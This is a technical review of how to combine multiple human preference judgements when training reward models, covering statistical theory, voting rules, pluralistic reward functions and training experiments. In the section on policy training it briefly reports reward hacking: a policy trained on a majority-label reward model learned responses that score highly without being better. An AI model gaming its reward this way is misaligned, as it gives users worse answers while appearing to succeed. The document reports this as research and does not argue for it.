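The example is convincing, but the number of prompts with two or more majority-approved responses is weaker evidence. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, almost exactly the share the researchers found. The result does show that raters often found several responses acceptable. If they had been asked to pick one winner, many of their choices might have been close.

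An unstable choice can still be useful for training. Someone who chooses the short answer on four days out of five has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. But the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have had no preference for a model to learn.

A majority label works well when raters disagree because some of them made a mistake, as in the Paris comparison. When raters disagree because their preferences differ, a soft label may be better, depending on the kind of difference. If everyone's preference is unstable, a soft label of 80% for the short necklace answer describes the typical rater well, but if 20% of people always want the long answer, the same label doesn't describe any individual. In that case, the developer could ask users how much detail they want, or have the policy give a short answer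 and offer more.

A developer could learn how much of the disagreement is lasting without repeating the whole dataset. Two raters could each judge the same 500 comparisons twice, several days apart. This would take 2,000 judgements, or 4% of a budget of 50,000, and would measure how often each rater repeats their own judgement and how often the two raters agree, both to within a few percentage points.

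## What statistical theory says about repeating a label

A second or third opinion on a comparison can correct a mistake or reveal a real difference in taste. Its value to a reward model depends on which is more common, how the developer combines the opinions and what else the money could have bought.

### How often a majority of three is right

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each rater picks it with the same probability p, whatever the others do. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

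agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

In OpenAI's summarization project, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each rater is right with probability p = 0.83. A majority of three is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, so the two extra judgements cut the error rate by more than half, from 17% to about 8%. A fourth rater would agree with the majority about 78% of the time, which is the sum of 0.92 × 0.83 (both right) and 0.08 × 0.17 (both wrong).

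In the project, the majority agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers can stand in for a fourth rater because they also agreed with single raters 72% of the time. The match with the predicted figure does not establish that majority labels were right 92% of the time, because some comparisons are much harder than others, and the same 72% can come from very different mixtures of easy and hard ones.

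| Mixture of comparisons | Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority agrees with a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 72% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Half easy (95% of raters right), half hard (63% right) | 72% | 79% | 84% | 75% |
| 44% obvious, 56% coin tosses | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The measured 77% rules out the last row, which leaves no room for improvement, but the second row would fit if the measurement were off by two points. In that row, the majority is still wrong on 31% of the hard comparisons, where a developer most needs help.

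The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it overestimates their accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, because raters who are right only 17% of the time would also agree 72% of the time.

### What a reward model learns from each kind of label

Not every label has to be right, because a reward model learns from thousands of them. In the Paris comparison, single labels and soft labels had the same expected loss. A label for A counts as 1, a label for B as 0 and a soft label as a fraction in between. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected loss is the same for any kind of label whose average equals the share of people who prefer A.

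Majority labels have a different average from single labels. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three raters will choose A 65% of the time, and a majority of nine will choose it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels learns how often a panel would choose A, which is more often than a single rater would.

| Share who prefer A | Target with single or soft labels | Target with a majority of three | Target with a majority of nine |
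|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% (margin 0.41) | 65% (margin 0.61) | 73% (margin 1.01) |
| 80% | 80% (margin 1.39) | 90% (margin 2.15) | 98% (margin 3.91) |

Majorities of three make these margins about one and a half times as large, and majorities of nine make them between two and a half and three times as large. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the responses, which stays the same. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every score by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by 1.5, so a developer who tunes the penalty can undo most of the inflation. But a developer who uses the margin to forecast how people will vote will overestimate the share who prefer the higher-scoring response.

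### How the error falls as raters are added

The averages above describe what a reward model would learn from unlimited data. With a limited number of comparisons, its scores also contain random error. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022, revised 2026) calculates how extra raters reduce that error.

In this model, m raters each give a yes-or-no label to the same n items, and each item is a list of numbers x, called its features. Each rater says yes with probability σ(θ·x), where θ is a hidden list of weights and θ·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Every rater has the same weights, so in the simplest version two raters label the same item differently only by chance.

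This is close to how a reward model works. In the design that Fang and colleagues describe, the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The reward margin is then a sum of the differences between the two responses' features, with the same weights. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as x. The match is exact only if the features stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole language model along with the final layer.

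Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the weights. All-labels training fits a logistic regression to all nm labels. The other method reduces each item to its majority label and fits the same regression to the n results. They measure the error in the direction of the weights and the error in their length. The direction determines which response in each comparison gets the higher score, so an error there is a classification error. The length determines how large the margins are, so an error there affects calibration but not which response wins. For example, doubling every weight doubles every margin and leaves the winners unchanged.

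| | All-labels training | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction if the logistic model is right | Falls in proportion to 1/m | Falls in proportion to 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction if the logistic model is wrong | Stops falling beyond some number of raters | Falls in proportion to 1/√m |
| Length of the weights | Correct if the model is right, otherwise off by a roughly fixed factor | Too long by a factor that grows with √m |

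If the logistic model is right, going from four raters to sixteen cuts the variance to a quarter with all-labels training but only to half with majority labels. A majority label provides little information about the weights unless the vote could have gone either way. With m raters, only comparisons within about 1/√m of an even split meet that condition. For the rest, the majority is almost certain to choose the more popular response. Only about one item in √m is therefore informative, so nm judgements provide about as much information as n√m would if every label were used.

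The size of this loss depends on how many comparisons are close. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β, where the share of comparisons within a small distance ε of an even split is proportional to ε^β. With m raters, the variance with majority labels then scales as m^(β/2 − 1). The 1/√m in the table is the case β = 1, which applies when the features follow a normal distribution. If close calls are very common and β is near 0, the estimate improves with more raters almost as fast as it does with all-labels training. If they are so rare that β is above 2, extra raters make the estimate worse, because the labels become so consistent that some set of weights fits them almost perfectly. The training loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, without determining their direction.

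Majority labels do better when the logistic curve is the wrong description of how people vote. Suppose raters answer at random a fifth of the time. Even an obviously better response then gets only 90% of the votes, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts nearly 100% at a large margin. All-labels training has to fit a curve that approaches 100% to votes that level off at 90%. In this situation the variance of the direction is proportional to

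(link error + noise / m) / n

where the link error measures the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one. Extra raters shrink only the second term. A majority of nine, by contrast, picks a response with 90% support 99.9% of the time, so the random answers almost disappear from the labels.

In this model, using the wrong curve makes the estimated direction noisier, but the estimate is still right with enough comparisons. This result assumes that the part of the features that affects the votes is statistically independent of the rest. That may not be true of real text, since an answer with more facts is usually also longer.

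A developer can also avoid the choice by estimating the true curve from the data and then refitting with every label, which brings back the faster 1/m rate. Refitting with good enough estimates of each rater's reliability also works. Neither method is possible with only the majority labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that one can't determine the length of the weights from these labels without knowing how many raters voted and how their votes relate to the margin. A few decisive raters can produce the same majority labels as many hesitant ones.

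### Thirty thousand judgements, spent in two ways

Cheng and colleagues compare the schemes on the same items, so they don't address whether a developer should have bought more items instead. Their rates suggest an answer, but the following comparison is inferred from those rates and is not a result in the paper.

A developer with 30,000 judgements could collect one on each of 30,000 comparisons or three on each of 10,000. If the logistic model is right, training on all the labels gives a variance proportional to 1/(nm), where n is the number of comparisons and m is the number of labels on each. Both plans have nm = 30,000, so they do equally well. Training on majority labels gives a variance proportional to 1/(n√m). With three labels on each of 10,000 comparisons, n√m is about 17,300, so the 30,000 judgements give the same precision as about 17,300 single labels.

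If the logistic model is wrong, the variance with one label on each of 30,000 comparisons is (link error + noise)/30,000. With three labels on each of 10,000 comparisons, it is (link error + noise/3)/10,000, which equals (3 × link error + noise)/30,000. Repeating labels can therefore make the variance up to three times as large.

| Use of 30,000 judgements | Relative variance if the model is right | Relative variance if the model is wrong |
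|---|---|---|
| 30,000 comparisons, one rater each | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 comparisons, three raters each, all labels | 1 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 10,000 comparisons, three raters each, majority labels | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |

Single labels are at least as good in every row. Majority labels are resistant to a wrong model, which matters to a developer who already has several judgements per comparison but isn't a reason to buy them.

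The figures for majority labels are rough, because the rates ignore constants and describe large numbers of raters. With three raters and a correct logistic model, a majority label carries as much information about the reward margin as 2.25 single labels when people are evenly split, 1.6 when 80% prefer one response, and slightly less than one when 90% do. The 10,000 majority labels therefore can't be worth more than 22,500 single labels, even if every comparison is evenly split.

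This calculation also assumes that a new comparison costs only the price of the judgement. Suppose instead that an expert has to write each prompt for $3, and a judgement costs $1. Then $30,000 buys 7,500 comparisons with one judgement each or 5,000 with three. Repeating gives 15,000 judgements, twice as many, so it is the better choice when training on all labels with a correct model. It is also slightly better with majority labels, because 5,000 × √3 is about 8,700, which is more than 7,500. A developer with many user prompts and cheaply generated responses is closer to the original assumption, while one who needs difficult medical questions is closer to this example.

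A developer who also wants to measure agreement needs overlap only on a sample.

### Getting more from one rater

Asking a rater for a graded answer is another way to reduce noise. Liu and colleagues give each option on a preference scale a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and train on that number as if it were a soft label. They assume only that the labels are unbiased, meaning that their average over raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response.

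In one of their examples, 80% of people prefer response A. A rater who can only choose a side returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, they might return 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06. The average of three binary votes would have a variance of 0.053, so under this assumption one answer with a tie option is almost as precise as three binary votes.

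Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Tossing a coin that lands on A 75% of the time turns a graded label of 0.75 into a binary one, but adds noise and no information. They show that finer labels therefore never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that a reward model's loss on its training data will be close to its loss on new comparisons. The theorem does not guarantee that finer labels reduce the complexity by much, if at all. It also covers soft labels from several raters, but for a fixed number of comparisons rather than a fixed number of judgements.

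The assumption is hard to meet. A rater knows how strongly they prefer A, not how many other people do, and someone with a strong minority taste will honestly answer "much better" for a response that most people dislike. Liu and colleagues point out that only the average has to be right. They cite the statistician Francis Galton's report of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, which averaged 1,197 pounds when the true figure was 1,198. But those guesses could have been too high on average, and there is a specific reason to expect such a bias with preference scales. NVIDIA's two groups of raters used the same scale differently, one clustering around "better" and the other around zero. On similar comparisons, at most one group's answers can match the shares of the population that prefer each response.

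They suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the number a definite meaning, but the rater must now predict other people's votes, and may be worse at that than at giving their own opinion.

Even so, developers often discard graded ratings they have already paid for. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's raters for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference. Meta treated the two strongest as equivalent and discarded comparisons rated at the other two levels.

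### When majority labels and pooled labels pick different winners

So far, we have assumed that all raters share the same underlying preferences. When their preferences differ, majority labels can change which response gets the highest score, as well as the size of the margins.

Suppose five people compare answers to a question about removing limescale from a kettle. Answer A is one line, B is a short paragraph and C fills a page. Three people like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other two want some detail and rank them B, C, A. All five vote on every pair.

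| Pair | Votes | Majority label | Share predicted by a reward model trained on all the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 to 2 for A | A | 42% for A |
| A and C | 3 to 2 for A | A | 78% for A |
| B and C | 5 to 0 for B | B | 82% for B |

With majority labels, A beats both rivals and scores highest. When the reward model trains on all 15 votes, B scores highest, 0.31 above A, even though most people prefer A to B.

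This happens because one score per response can't reproduce all three results. To match the votes on A against B and A against C, A's score would have to be 0.41 higher than each of the others. B and C would then have equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. At the lowest loss, the predictions for individual pairs are inaccurate, but each response's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. B won 7 of its 10 votes, A won 6 and C won 2, so B must get the highest score.

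Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds generally. When a reward model trains on pooled votes from people with different preferences, it ranks responses by their average share of votes against all the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The theorem covers any hidden context, their term for anything that affects the votes but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater had.

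Single labels and soft labels have the same expected loss as pooled votes, so they also rank B first. By the same theorem, majority labels rank responses by how many others they beat head to head, which is known as the Copeland rule. Choosing between majority labels and the other schemes therefore also means choosing between two voting rules.

Neither rule is always better. Three out of five people like A best, but the other two like it least. Nobody puts B last, so B looks like a sensible compromise if a developer has to give everyone the same kind of answer.

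Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the compromise is a mistake. One option is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. A second is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the rest, and a third is worth 2 points to everyone. The first has the highest average value, at 6 points against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Pooling the votes still ranks the second option first, because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

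Majority labels wouldn't always favour the most valuable option either. In another of their examples, a company asks high school students whether they want a chatbot to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the students asked are from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. For a minority, the information could determine whether they can afford college. The chatbot would learn to mention the grants less under either labelling scheme.

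No scheme can fully solve this with comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't record how much each rater gains or loses. Suppose half of the raters gain 3 points from a response and the other half lose 1. The vote is evenly split, and the response is good on average. If half gained 1 point and the other half lost 3, the vote would still be evenly split, but the response would be bad on average.

Pooled votes have two further weaknesses. First, the result depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Without the page-long answer, A would beat B by three votes to two under either scheme. Second, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who want one line claimed to prefer the full page to the paragraph, the one-line answer, A, would come first with 6 votes, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence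 a product might.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and with a single pair the schemes can pick different winners only by chance. They can still produce conflicting results across prompts if the reward model learns general scores for one-line, one-paragraph and one-page answers.

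### Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

A developer could also train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, so that a response people disagree about gets a wider range. But Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone don't fully determine this range, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They set the scale by adding rough ratings of whether each response passes a low threshold and a high one.

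*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes using several weighted reward functions instead of one. The total weight of the functions that rank one response above another is meant to match the share of people who prefer that response. In the kettle example, giving 60% of the weight to a function that ranks the answers A, B, C and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A reproduces all three votes exactly. The developer could then train a separate policy on each function and let users choose between the policies or show them answers from both.

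The number of functions doesn't have to grow with the number of raters. The researchers measure the error as the average squared gap between the two shares, and prove that reaching an error of ε takes at most a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. A sampling argument shows why. If a developer picked k people at random and gave each their own reward function, the average squared gap would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would be enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of about 10 percentage points.

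Finding those functions is harder than proving that they exist. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can always find a perfect match, even with one prompt and every vote share known exactly. An efficient method may still find a close match, and the researchers propose a practical procedure for building one.

They also prove that a developer can drop functions with extreme views without losing much accuracy, but this guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of disagreement. Suppose the error is 0.01 and even the best single function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time. If the developer sets the cutoff for extreme views at three times that rate, plus the allowance the theorem requires, a function would have to disagree with people more than 100% of the time to be dropped.

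The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people either. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the votes on every pair split evenly. They also split evenly if half rank the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then everyone's second choice is A instead of B. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

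This approach treats disagreement as information, but in principle it doesn't need several raters for every comparison. If a share p of people prefer a response and n of them vote, random variation in the vote adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared gap. The addition is the same whichever reward functions the developer is testing, so with enough comparisons single labels will still identify the best set, though they make every set look worse than it is. With one vote per comparison, the average addition is half the rate at which two raters disagree, or 0.14 if they agree 72% of the time. A developer can estimate that rate from a sample of comparisons with two raters each and subtract half of it from the average squared gap.

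## Training experiments that compare labelling schemes

Statistical theory predicts that a reward model trained on majority labels will exaggerate its margins. It may also be worse at picking the better response, but that depends on how raters behave, so researchers have to train models to find out. The most direct test is to take one set of judgements, combine them in different ways and train otherwise identical models on the results.

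### Which labels predict more choices

In *Diverging Preferences*, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one reward model on majority labels and another on all the labels. They held back 500 comparisons from each dataset and measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response a rater had chosen, counting every rater's judgement.

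On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was right 66.3% of the time and the one trained on all labels 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. These gaps could easily be due to chance. If the two models picked different winners in a fifth of the 500 comparisons, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 2 percentage points. The researchers also trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly, and training on all labels then did slightly better than training on majority labels, at 67.5% to 66.9%.

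No reward model could get close to 100% on this test, because the raters disagree with one another. If three raters choose A and one chooses B, a model can match at most three of the four.

Fang and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels on four datasets. Three of them, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain human judgements. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models serve as raters, and each one's vote goes to the response it scores higher. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side. If two raters choose A, one chooses B and one declares a tie, A gets 2.5 of the 4 votes, so the soft label is 0.625 and the majority label is A. They discarded comparisons with an even vote, which have no majority label but could have been given a soft label of 0.5.

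They trained reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on two public benchmarks. RewardBench consists mainly of comparisons in which one response is clearly better. PPE-P consists of votes by users of the public evaluation site Arena, whose choices are much harder to predict. The researchers measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an outcome and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The table shows eight of their pairings, with the soft-label result first in each cell and the majority-label result second.

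| Training data | Parameters | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% / 75.9% | 59.3% / 57.1% | 0.236 / 0.295 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
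| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% / 77.7% | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.262 / 0.310 |

Neither scheme is consistently more accurate. Soft labels scored higher on RewardBench in five of the eight pairings, and majority labels in the other three. On PPE-P, the two schemes never differed by more than 2.2 points, and each led in some pairings.

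The MultiPref results show how unstable such comparisons can be. On RewardBench, majority labels scored 13.9 points higher than soft labels with the smallest model and 4.2 points higher with the middle one, but 3.6 points lower with the largest. The 13.9-point lead was over a soft-label model that was right only 44.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. With 8-billion-parameter models, soft labels scored higher on both benchmarks for both datasets, but two datasets are too few to establish that larger models do better with soft labels.

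### Overconfident predictions

The Brier scores support the theory better. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning would score 0.25. All three MultiPref models trained on majority labels scored worse than 0.25 on PPE-P, although they picked the winner more than half the time.

This can happen because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a reward model picks the winner 60% of the time. If it always gives its pick a 60% chance of winning, its Brier score is 0.24. If it always gives its pick a 90% chance, the score is 0.33, even though its picks are the same.

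With soft labels, the MultiPref models scored between 0.234 and 0.248, slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. Soft labels don't guarantee good calibration, though, since both HelpSteer3 models scored above 0.25 with either soft or majority labels. On HelpSteer2, majority labels tied with soft labels for the smallest model and did better for the largest.

Overconfidence also does less harm on a benchmark where one response is clearly better. The 3-billion-parameter MultiPref model had a better Brier score on RewardBench when trained on majority labels (0.194) than on soft labels (0.209), because it picked the better response more often and many of its confident predictions were correct.

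*Diverging Preferences* contains similar evidence about confidence. On MultiPref comparisons where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. On comparisons that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on all labels made the reward model less confident in both cases, although more confidence would have been justified where raters agreed.

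### Finding the comparisons that divide people

A developer might hope to use a small reward margin as a warning that people will disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by using each model's margins to look for comparisons on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses. It measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen divided comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

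None of the Bradley-Terry models trained for the study did better than guessing. On MultiPref, the AUROC was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.482 with majority labels and 0.489 with all labels. Two much larger reward models from other developers, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

For models trained on combined labels to predict helpfulness scores, the average gap between the two predicted scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. For sharply divided comparisons it was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie. Training on all the labels should in theory shrink the gap on divided comparisons, but the model has to recognize from the text alone that a comparison will divide people, which the models in these experiments mostly couldn't do.

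The researchers therefore trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, described by a mean and a standard deviation. The difference between two responses' scores also has a range. A draw from that range counts as a vote for a tie if it falls between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference if it falls between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference if it is larger. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these votes match the raters' actual votes.

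In the example below, A's mean score is 0.5 higher than B's in both columns, and only the standard deviation of the difference changes.

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B much better | Almost 0% | 16% |

In the first column, people see little difference between the responses, while in the second, many have strong preferences but disagree. A model with one score per response would give both comparisons a small margin, so it couldn't distinguish them.

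During training, the researchers also allowed the two responses' scores to rise and fall together, because a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. They based the strength of this link on how many raters had called the comparison a tie.

This model predicted raters' choices about as well as the Bradley-Terry models, with accuracies of 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. It was better at identifying comparisons that divided raters, with AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.582. Another model, which predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. It treated a response as divisive if it predicted many 1s and many 5s.

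Predicting a range doesn't always help. The researchers also trained an earlier range-predicting model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and preference strength. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549 and its accuracy was only 53.3%. Some of the newer model's advantage may therefore come from using ties and preference strength, which the Bradley-Terry models also ignored.

An AUROC of 0.615 is also of limited practical use. About 11% of MultiPref comparisons are sharply divided. Suppose the model's estimates of divisiveness were normally distributed, with equal spread for the divided comparisons and the rest. If a developer flagged the 10% of comparisons with the highest estimates, about one in five of those would be sharply divided, and the developer would miss more than four-fifths of the divided comparisons. The researchers argue that training such a model is cheaper than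 collecting several judgements on every comparison, but a developer still needs repeated judgements to train the model and can't rely on its estimates to replace them.

The reward model that predicts scores from 1 to 5 may still be useful for choosing which prompts to examine by hand. The researchers applied it to WildBench, a set of test prompts taken from real conversations with AI systems, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. For 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused. Another 8 were unclear about what the user wanted. The benchmark's AI judge favoured the compliant response in all 21 cases. Without the same check on 50 random prompts, we can't tell how much the reward model helped.

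### Where the extra accuracy came from

Fang and colleagues also trained a model that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation. Without further information, it was sometimes more accurate and sometimes less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same soft labels. With 3 billion parameters and trained on MultiPref, it scored 73.2% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model. With 1 billion parameters and trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 68.7%, compared with 72.2%.

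Accuracy improved much more when the researchers added labels for whether each response passed a low and a high quality threshold. They designed these labels to fix the scale of the means and standard deviations. On MultiPref, accuracy for a model with 3 billion parameters rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the extra labels.

But the labels also included knowledge from three other AI systems: an existing reward model from Skywork, which scored 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and two language models from DeepSeek acting as judges, which scored 86.1% and 81.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a better judge rather than from representing human disagreement. Training a model with only one score per response on the same extra labels would help separate the two explanations.

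### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because it affects what the policy learns. Fang and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter language model. They tried best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the final responses to 500 prompts in place of human judges.

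In best-of-N sampling, soft and majority labels gave similar results. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon began to produce worse responses, while the policy trained with the soft-label reward model maintained its quality better. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but that aren't better.

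The size of the scores may explain part of this difference. Majority labels led to larger score margins, which don't affect best-of-N sampling but would weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model, relative to the reward, if the researchers used the same penalty setting for every reward model. They list only one setting, 0.02.

The model with means and standard deviations but no threshold labels also deteriorated quickly, although it had trained on soft labels. A scaling problem could also explain this, since comparisons alone don't determine the scale of its scores. Tuning the penalty separately for each reward model, or rescaling the scores before training, would show whether majority labels do any harm beyond the scaling problem.

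A developer who knows the standard deviation can also choose responses by a low percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. The 10th percentile, for example, is about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores 0.72, so the developer would choose a response with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which scores 1.09. Fang and colleagues found that lower percentiles gave better results in best-of-N sampling with their threshold models. A developer should be careful with this rule if the standard deviation reflects differences in taste, because it would favour responses that few people dislike over ones that many people love.

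### Five schemes for ratings of single responses

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared more schemes than either of these studies, but with a different kind of data. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, one at a time, on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. The responses came from a language model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some offensive ones. The raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, or about 3.1 per response.

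The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways. They used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, to train seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. The table gives the average change in toxicity from the untrained models, so a more negative number means less toxicity. The last column gives the estimated number of labels each scheme yields.

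| Scheme | Change in toxicity | Estimated number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 | At most 1,761 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and point out that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. However, the schemes probably produced training sets of very different sizes. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring full consensus would leave only about 260 responses, while keeping every rating gives about 21 times as many labels. DPO also needs pairs of responses, which the researchers had to construct from ratings of single responses, so the final training sets may have differed in size by a different factor.

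The researchers did control for the number of ratings when they compared models trained on women's ratings with models trained on men's. The models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between models trained on all ratings and models trained on the majority rating.

Comparing average ratings with the first rater's ratings is fairer, because both schemes give one label for each of the same 1,761 responses. Using the averages reduced toxicity by 0.229, and using the first ratings reduced it by 0.146. Combining about three ratings per response therefore seems to have helped, but it also took about three times as many judgements. Keeping all the ratings separate gave three times as many labels as averaging but almost the same result, so the number of labels can't explain all the differences between schemes.

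The majority scheme did little better than the first rater alone, even though it used about three times as many judgements. Voting is a poor fit for a five-point scale. If three raters answer 1, 2 and 4, no answer has a majority, and the developer must use another rule or drop the response. The average is 2.33, which rounds to 2. If the ratings are 1, 1 and 4, a vote gives 1 and ignores the third rater, while the average is 2.

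The study also tested simpler scales, using all the ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument that finer answers contain less noise. But the researchers made the simpler scales by merging the original answers, and the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

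A larger fall in toxicity isn't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted, because a model could reduce toxicity by giving bland or unhelpful answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but on only 50 responses. The results may also depend heavily on DPO. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together in another experiment, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reduced it by only 0.020. Because GRPO had such a small effect overall, the choice of labelling scheme may matter much less under it.

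### Training only on comparisons that raters agree about

Full consensus did worst in that study, but it also had the least data. Two other studies chose training comparisons by how much raters agreed on them, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed.

In the older experiment, from 2023, Gooding and Mansoor used only the comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset that more than one person had judged. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels similar to the full dataset, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

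The reward model trained on the set with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the set with the highest agreement. The model trained on the set with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst and learned more slowly. This is unsurprising because some comparisons in that set split the raters almost evenly, which makes their labels close to arbitrary.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the winning set, which had a spread of agreement levels. The test comparisons were a random sample, so they mixed easy and hard cases, which favours a reward model trained on a similar mixture. The researchers also gave priority to comparisons with many judgements when they selected by agreement, so the winning set may have beaten the random one partly because its labels were more reliable.

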